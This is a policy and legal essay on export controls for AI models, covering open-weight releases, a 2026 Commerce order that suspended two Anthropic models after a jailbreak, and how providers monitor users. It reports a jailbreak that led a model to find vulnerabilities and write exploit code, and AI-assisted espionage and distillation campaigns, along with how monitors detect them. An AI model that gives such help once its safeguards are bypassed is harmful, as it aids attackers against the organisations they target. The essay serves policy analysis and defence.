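CSET argues that section 744.6 avoids the problem of prior restraint because it controls what people do rather than the information they release. This is convincing for the engineer, who works for a particular client. It would be much less convincing if BIS used the section to stop her from publishing weights, since publishing would then be the activity that needed a licence. The knowledge requirement would also be hard to meet, because someone who posts a file publicly seldom knows that a particular weapons laboratory will use it.

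The section has a large gap for conventional arms. Congress extended the underlying power in December 2022 to cover support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", and in July 2024 BIS proposed using the extended power. But the text in force in August 2026 still covered only the weapons programmes and military intelligence. An American who adapted a public model for a Chinese tank factory would probably need permission from the State Department instead, under its rules on helping foreigners with weapons.

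Neither set of rules covers foreigners working abroad with published weights, unless they are acting for a US person. Both therefore leave out most of the people who could misuse a published model.

### Controls on hardware and hosting

Someone who downloads weights still needs a computer to run them. *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into the chips. They would produce a cryptographic record of their work, called an attestation, and would limit large jobs that lacked one. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks this system would probably need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and acknowledges the problem of older chips that lack the mechanism.

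Such limits could slow someone who wants to retrain a model on billions of tokens or run it for thousands of users. Like the rule on rented chips, they would miss small fine-tuning jobs. Users can also compress many models to run on ordinary computers, and Henderson and colleagues noted in 2023 that people were already running versions of Llama on a MacBook.

Websites that host weights can take them down, and companies that run open-weight models for customers can close accounts. Both measures make a dangerous model less convenient to get, which may deter casual users, but they don't remove copies people have already saved.

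### Meta's ban on military use

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the licence that comes with the weights. Meta's terms for Llama 2 banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted the model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions that arise in military operations. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

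The researchers built ChatBIT from a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record contained 500 tokens, one training pass through them would take about 4 × 10^18 operations (6 × 13 billion × 50 million). A single H100 chip could do that in under three hours, so limits on computing power would hardly have stopped them. The records were probably the scarcer resource. Reuters could not confirm how well ChatBIT worked.

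Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also said a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

Henderson and colleagues had already explained why such terms fail. The violator may live in a country that won't enforce them, the developer may never find out who the violator is, and suing costs money. Meta learned about ChatBIT because its makers described it in a public paper. If they had kept the project secret, Meta would have had no evidence of it.

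Licence terms have more effect on companies that have assets in countries with functioning courts. A European drone manufacturer would probably check Meta's terms with its lawyers and then choose another model. The terms also give hosting sites a reason to remove modified versions. But they have the least effect on states and criminals, the users export controls are mainly meant to stop.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

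In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malicious software called LAMEHUG, sent to Ukrainian officials, used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The software reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access, but the hackers could then have run the same model on their own server.

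Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had presented a self-driving military vehicle powered by DeepSeek. A Chinese company was using a Chinese model in China, so the only American controls likely to matter were those on chips.

In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The security blog Cyber and Ramen, which examined files from the attacker's server, found that DeepSeek had drafted attack plans and that Claude, a hosted model, had also helped. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells hosted access, so the case does not show that the attack depended on the weights being downloadable.

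These cases show that soldiers and criminals use open-weight models, but they give little idea of how much difference the models made. The models in all three came at least partly from Chinese developers, and an American licence requirement for publishing weights would not have applied to them.

### Would a review before release be lawful?

Since so little can be controlled afterwards, some people want governments to review powerful models before developers publish the weights. US law does not currently require this, and none of the cases above concerned weights.

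Supporters of a review can argue that weights resemble object code more than source code, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, and that the government would be regulating what the file does. They can also cite the gun-file exception as a precedent and the Fifth Circuit's point that a mistaken release is permanent.

Opponents can reply that researchers do study weights, publish findings about them and need the files to check one another's work. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, but another court could adopt its reasoning. The opinion also describes what a licensing scheme for speech would need in order to survive:

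- The delay must be short and fixed in advance.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The government may also have to go to court itself and prove its case, although judges disagree about whether this always applies.

The current export licensing system would have difficulty meeting these conditions. ECRA exempts licensing decisions from most ordinary court review, and "national security" is as open-ended a standard as it was in 1999. A purpose-built scheme with a 30-day limit, published test thresholds and a right of appeal would be much more likely to meet them. A weaker scheme would probably not qualify for the narrow national security exception, because the harm from a general-purpose model usually depends on what others later do with it.

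### Would it be wise?

The main argument for a review is that it happens before release, when the developer still has the only copies and one decision about that developer affects every future user. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so testing at that stage is practical.

Santana Gomes objects that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unapproved tools with little oversight, and hurt countries that cannot train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. For many of the others, a downloaded model is the main way to run AI without depending on a foreign company.

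Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that withholding weights protects national security at all, because attackers can extract training data and imitate a model by querying it through an API. This objection seems overstated, because imitating a large model takes money and skill, while publication gives everyone the original. Their complaint that policymakers worry too much about weapons of mass destruction is stronger. A review confined to those weapons would almost certainly have cleared Llama 2, which was poor at science by today's standards but good enough for ChatBIT's makers to build on.

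In terms of marginal risk, the case for a review is strongest for the few models with a dangerous capability that no published model can yet be adapted to provide.

An easy first step, based on the encryption rules, would be to require notice but not permission. Those rules let programmers email the notice when they posted their code. For model weights, officials would need it several weeks before publication so that they had time to test the model and, if necessary, go to court.

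## Is access to a hosted model an export?

A government can still intervene after a hosted model is released. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to cut foreigners off from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. The order relied on the assumption that a foreigner who sends a question to a model on an American server and reads the answer has received an export. No court has ruled on that assumption.

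### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests for risky cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

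On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

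American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

The two sides disagreed about what led to the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws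 in it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

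Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them.
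- It would work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases.
- It would tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for government research.

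One customer had gone to court in the meantime. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and arguing, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. The legal questions remain open because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

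### The two powers Commerce cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

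Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for identifying such technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. They also asked what evidence Commerce had (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences. Even if that is true in general, it doesn't explain how the two models came to count as emerging technology under the statute.

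The second provision is section 744.22 of the EAR, the catch-all clause on the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick's letter did refer to them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he wrote that officials feared such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

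The letter thus extended a clause about a few countries' spies to nearly everyone outside the United States. A Canadian programmer in Toronto needed a licence, while an American secretly working for Russian military intelligence did not. Officials refuse applications under section 744.22 by default, so under that policy the programmer would have had little chance of getting a licence.

The government would answer that, because of diversion, a bar limited to Russia would achieve little: a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in a Finnish student's name within minutes. BIS used similar reasoning in its November 2026 chip rule, but that rule named five countries and exempted companies with US headquarters. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but considers it unprecedented to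 impose a worldwide requirement on that ground.

### What counts as a release

Even a valid licence requirement applies only if the company is exporting something. When the recipient is a foreign person inside the United States, there must be a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Ordinarily, the company then needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that person's home country. The June letter covered every destination, so the person's home country was irrelevant.

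A Fable 5 customer sends prompts and receives text, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. On that reading, a customer who could never inspect the weights has not received them.

BIS had also published three opinions on cloud computing, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

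- **2009.** A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of data that customers produce with it and send abroad.
- **2011.** The company therefore needs no deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- **2014.** Customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it have not received an export of software.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. Commerce could argue that BIS was answering a question about ordinary software, and Latham & Watkins agrees that the opinions depend on their facts. But BIS based its opinion on the fact that the users downloaded nothing, and people who use Fable 5 download nothing either.

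Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still before the Senate when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority. One of its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because another supporter, John Moolenaar, said the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud computing, which suggests he thought it might do so already.

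Even if the bill passed, it might not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export. The House version covers remote access to any item subject to US export jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk. The Senate version is much narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, cloud infrastructure services, and users from countries such as China. It would leave out chatbot subscriptions, which are not infrastructure rentals, and users from countries such as Canada.

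As Morrison Foerster describes it, the November 2026 chip rule deals with remote access by controlling the transfer of the chips, which are physical items, so it does not have to treat the customer's use of them as an export.

The access theory may also conflict with the exemption for published software. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could use this exemption, although Fable 5's weights are not on any public website. If Commerce insisted that using the model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic could reply that it had offered the model to anyone willing to subscribe, and section 734.7 counts subscriptions open to the public as publication. The reply would fail if Anthropic's terms restricted what customers could pass on. Still, it is awkward for Commerce to argue that customers receive the model for the purpose of export but not for the purpose of publication.

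American sanctions law may not be a better fit than export control law, even though the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and Legion had argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify.

### Weights, access or answers

Lawyers have proposed three things that Anthropic might have been exporting.

| Possible export | Who would receive it | Argument for | Main difficulty |
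|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Staff or partners who handle the files | Closest to what export law usually means by technology | Customers never get them |
| Access | Every foreign user | Matches what Lutnick restricted | BIS had said that using cloud software is not an export |
| Each answer | The user who asked for it | The user plainly receives the text | Few answers contain controlled information, and they are hard to pick out |

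Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export controls, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Perhaps for this reason, Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted those employees, though only for Mythos 5.

Access to a hosted model is closer than possession to what worries officials. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A foreign agency can use a hosted model to find flaws in a bank's software without holding a copy of the model. But export law was built around possession. Even the abandoned entry for model weights, 4E091, put no new restrictions on apps and APIs. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR's definition of technology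 has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

### Does the answer count as technology?

The output theory avoids the dispute about release because the EAR define technology by its content, not by who or what produced it. If a model writes out a controlled manufacturing method for a user in Minsk, the user has received the same technology as if an engineer had emailed it.

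Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this theory. It describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapons and military equipment. An expert in the State Department's arms export rules helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers asked only straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests show that models produce text resembling controlled data, but not how useful that text is.

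Developers might argue that models learn from public text, so their answers fall under the exemption for published information. Just Security counters that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that a private answer to one user is not a publication. This is persuasive for original designs, but less so for an answer that merely rearranges a textbook.

It is also unclear who the exporter is. Just Security argues that the company that built and runs the model is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. BIS's 2009 opinion could support the opposite view, since it treated the customer, not the owner of the computers, as the exporter of what the customer made with them. But that customer rented only the machines and supplied the expertise. Someone who asks a hosted model for a guidance algorithm gets the expertise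 from the provider's model, so Just Security's view seems stronger here.

If the provider is the exporter, it is strictly liable for civil penalties, so it can be penalised even for violations it did not know about. Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day and one in a million contains controlled technology, making 100 possible violations a day. A filter that caught 99 per cent of them would still miss one a day, and if it also wrongly blocked one in a thousand harmless answers, it would block about 100,000 of them. Real filters would also have difficulty classifying the answers, because even human experts can take hours to decide whether a document is controlled. The result may also depend on the reader's nationality, which the model cannot reliably determine.

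Treating a model's answers as controlled technology fits the Anthropic order badly. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The Amazon report was about software flaws and one exploit demonstration. The closest list entries are probably those on intrusion software, and the technology control for that software exempts vulnerability disclosure. The same answer could therefore be exempt when a software company's own engineer receives it and controlled when an attacker does, so control would again depend on purpose.

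If a model's controlled answers are the export, a complete ban on access is hard to justify, because a licence requirement for those answers would not cover harmless ones such as translated recipes. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

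### The argument from distillation

The Harvard Law Review expected the Commerce Department to argue that access to a hosted model amounts to a transfer because it allows distillation. A foreign laboratory can train its own model on the hosted model's answers and gain some of the same abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

Harvard's reply is based on a comparison with object code, from which an engineer can sometimes work backwards to the source code. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to trigger it. The comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because a company that sends object code to Brazil has exported software, whether or not anyone can recover the source code. Anthropic's best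 argument about users abroad remains that it sends them no part of the model.

Volume also distinguishes distillation from ordinary use. A laboratory that wants a billion tokens of training text needs a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A single customer asking 100 questions a day would take about 27 years to collect them, but someone using 1,000 accounts at the same rate would need only ten days. A narrow skill might take far fewer answers. These figures suggest that distillation is a good reason to restrict bulk use and look for groups of linked accounts, but they do not show that each customer has received the model. Fable 5 already had a targeted safeguard of this kind at launch. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Anthropic rerouted some distillation requests to an older model.

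A court could still accept that large-scale distillation transfers something of military value. It would then have to decide whether gradually copying a model's ability counts as an "export", when the law otherwise refers to commodities, software and technology.

### A capability test under another name

The strongest case for the government starts from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, which it says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. If someone can get past those safeguards, officials have reason to worry about all the capabilities they restrict, not only the few flaws that the first jailbreak turned up. The letter came three days after the release, when nobody could be sure that the next jailbreak would be as minor. Officials could also reverse the order,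 as they did within 18 days, but they could not have taken back what a foreign intelligence service learned from the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's strongest counterevidence is a comparison with other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, foreign users could still get every capability described in the report elsewhere, despite the order. However, a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might have unlocked more.

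Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Yet the government had acted on the belief that the old ones were not good enough. The two views are compatible only if officials thought a model this capable needed even stronger protection.

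The dispute was about what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. An ordinary end-use case depends on evidence about the buyer, such as Karni's order for far more spark gaps than a hospital could need. Lutnick named a general danger, foreign military intelligence, but no particular user or project. The resolution also mostly concerned the model. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after improving a classifier and promising to cooperate on testing and standards. Of the three commitments in the final letter, only the promise to report malicious activity concerned what customers were doing. The partial exemption of 26 June was closer to a normal end-user control, because officials considered the risk of diversion and approved organisations by name.

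Using an end-use clause this way let Commerce act within days, but Commerce did not have to say how much capability was too much, so other developers could not tell whether their models might be next. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it.

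The order also put pressure on developers to take part in a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June had invited them to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it did not impose mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary system coercive in practice.

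Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach. BIS could identify the technical properties that concern it and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers could then check their models against the entry before release. This would put the capability test in the part of the law designed for such tests. BIS would still have to establish that a foreign customer who uses a listed model on an American server has received an export.

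## Can the provider of a hosted model tell what its users intend?

When PerkinElmer received the order for 200 spark gaps, it saw one order and a delivery address. Unlike an exporter of goods, the provider of a hosted model sees every request a customer sends, often for months, and can cut the customer off halfway through a project. It should therefore be able to enforce end-use rules much better than a machine tool builder can. But it has to infer a purpose from text, and defenders and attackers often write the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from either.

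### The provider's tools

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced checks that resemble export controls, although most of these checks are based on contracts with their customers.

| Provider's tool | Export control counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Identifying the end user | The provider may know who opened an account but not who is using it |
| Regional and ownership limits | Rules based on destination or headquarters | The provider can apply them to every model, however weak |
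| Trusted-access programmes | Licences with conditions | A company usually makes the decision |
| Terms of use | End-use statements and bans on re-export | A breach normally costs the customer its access, not its liberty |
| Misuse monitoring | Red flags and visits to see where goods ended up | The provider can watch continuously |
| Account bans | Revoking a licence | A ban works at once, but the user can return under another name |

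An analyst told IT Brew that OpenAI's April 2025 check verified organisations that used its API but not the individual users behind them (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025). Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number (*Identity verification on Claude*). Proof of identity doesn't show what a user intends, and many requests reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that internal business tools and automated agents may pass on requests from people the provider has never dealt with. Similarly, chipmakers that sell through electronics distributors may never deal with the final buyers.

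Ownership is easier to check than intent. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company cannot use Claude if firms headquartered in places such as China own more than half of it, wherever it operates. A Singapore company with a 60 per cent Chinese owner is barred even if it only wants help scheduling hospital appointments. The customer's ownership also matters under the November 2026 chip rule. However, owners can hide their involvement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it.

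Trusted-access programmes are the closest thing to licensing. They give vetted users capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation.
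- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

OpenAI's terms for its security programme contain the equivalent of an end-use statement. The customer warrants that its answers are true, promises to use the models only for approved purposes, and may not share or sell access without consent. Approval covers security work on the customer's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission, much as export licensing officers consider whether a stated use suits the buyer.

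Unlike an exporter, a provider can also supply a weaker product for a single request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and Anthropic does something similar with Fable 5. An honest user who is wrongly flagged then gets a worse answer instead of losing their account.

### What monitoring has caught

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

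The users claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, and their individual requests looked legitimate too. Anthropic noticed them because their activity was so sustained, then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. The pattern of use contradicted the stated purpose only after the attacks had begun.

Another case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved export control evasion. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for foreign suppliers. The goods included German magnetometers, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. The manager also used Claude to write letters to suppliers that hid the real customer, and briefings to the manager's director that openly described the aim of evading European controls. A supplier would have seen only the letters, just as PerkinElmer could not read Karni's emails to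 Khan, but Anthropic had both the letters and the briefings. Even so, Anthropic found such work hard to detect because each request seemed mundane.

Users' intentions are even harder to judge in biology. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Such research could help produce a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

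Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. It does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If asked about their purpose, they would have given a wrong answer that they sincerely believed.

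Bans had limited effect. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access within days. In another case, Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write rocket guidance software, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

### The arithmetic of screening

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can't count the ones it missed. They therefore say little about how many malicious users monitoring catches. But even a very accurate monitor has difficulty when nearly everyone it watches is innocent. Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion users and that one in a million intends serious harm. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of the malicious users and only 0.1 per cent of the others:

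malicious users = 1.2 billion ÷ 1 million = 1,200

true flags = 90% × 1,200 = 1,080

false flags = 0.1% × 1,199,998,800 ≈ 1.2 million

chance that a flagged user is malicious = 1,080 ÷ (1,080 + 1.2 million) ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 intends harm, and the monitor misses 120 malicious users. Still, a flagged user is about 900 times as likely to be malicious as the average user. If staff spent ten minutes on each flag, they would need 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. A large company could afford that once a year, but if the monitor produced as many flags every week, the company would need about 5,200 reviewers.

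Combining signals helps a great deal if they are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on another more likely. In every row of the table except the last, each signal is assumed to be as accurate as the first.

| Flagged by | True flags | False flags | Chance that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1,080 | 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| Two independent signals | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |
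| Three independent signals | 875 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Two related signals, where the second wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people flagged by the first | 972 | 120,000 | 0.8% |

The last row is probably more realistic for two classifiers that both read the user's questions, because a virologist who sets off one will often set off the other. A different kind of evidence, such as a false identity or a stolen payment card, adds more than a second such classifier. In the chikungunya case, the content of the application and the link to a military institute together prompted Anthropic to investigate.

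Screening a smaller group mainly reduces the work of checking flags. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes plans to admit thousands of verified individuals. A monitor with the same error rates would produce about five false flags among 5,000 people, and staff could examine each one closely. But if only one member in a million were malicious, the group would almost certainly contain no malicious members, so every flag would almost certainly be false. If one in 1,000 were malicious, because attackers are keener to join, a flagged member would have about a 47 per cent chance of being malicious.

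False alarms would probably be more common in such a group, because security testers routinely do what attackers do. But even a 5 per cent rate would produce only about 250 false alarms to review.

### When does a flag become knowledge?

If answering a foreign user counts as an export, one flag from this monitor would not give the provider knowledge in the legal sense, because a chance of one in 1,100 is far below the "high probability" that US export law requires. Two independent signals would still leave the chance slightly below 50%. A flag is more like one of BIS's red flags, which call for inquiry.

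A provider that investigates its users can quickly gain knowledge of what they intend. An employee who read the Moscow manager's briefings would have known what the goods were for, and the company could hardly have kept helping to buy them. This gives providers a reason not to investigate, because a company that investigates more users learns of more violations it must act on. BIS's warning against self-blinding partly offsets this incentive, but BIS wrote it with sales staff in mind.

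It is unclear how that warning applies to automated monitoring. It would be unreasonable to treat a company as aware of 1.2 million automated flags that no employee has read, but a company that never reads any of them is behaving rather like the manager who tells a customer not to send the rest of a message. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will not keep their requests. A provider has a good defense against a charge of self-blinding if it offers such agreements to protect trade secrets, but not if it offered one to a particular customer after finding signs of misuse.

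### Types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention tests purpose without relying on what anyone admits. It treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks may well be telling the truth if it makes a few grams of nerve agent, but not if it has several tonnes. Karni's order for spark gaps was likewise inconsistent with its stated purpose.

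A provider could compare patterns of use with a user's stated purpose in the same way. In the espionage case, the type of work was better evidence than the amount. Someone testing a company's defences needs to show that an intruder could reach a database. The spies had Claude extract the data and sort it by its value as intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a defensive test. Claude was also carrying out several operations a second against targets in several countries, which was suspicious, but a large testing firm with automated tools might do the same.

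The number of messages matters more in distillation, which usually takes a great many answers. Anthropic says Alibaba ran a distillation campaign that, at its peak, exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 messages a day, far too many for a person typing but possible for a programmer's automated agent.

In another campaign, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would look like ordinary use. The total looked suspicious only once Anthropic knew the accounts belonged together. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by limiting each state to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes, however many laboratories hold them.

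The test works poorly for biological research. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, but an honest scientist might have sent as many. A weapons programme needs more chemicals to make more weapons, but it can reuse one good answer repeatedly. Chemical inspectors also know roughly how much of a substance a factory needs, while nobody has comparable figures for how many questions a vaccine laboratory asks.

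Trusted access makes it easier to compare users' questions with their stated purpose, because applicants describe their work in advance. If a team approved for measles research began asking how bird flu spreads through the air, the provider could ask why, even after only a few questions. An anonymous user has given no purpose for the provider to compare with the questions.

### The cost to honest users

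Reviewing 1.2 million false flags would mean reading the private conversations of 1.2 million innocent people. Some would concern illnesses, legal disputes or unpublished research. Monitoring also requires records, and Anthropic keeps the model's data for 30 days by default, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company plans to let automated monitoring run on records that stay in the customer's own storage, which would reduce the exposure of business secrets.

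Identity checks create another store of sensitive data. Persona, a contractor, holds the ID photographs and selfies that users submit to Anthropic. Anthropic says it uses them only to verify identity and meet legal and safety obligations. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users were still worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

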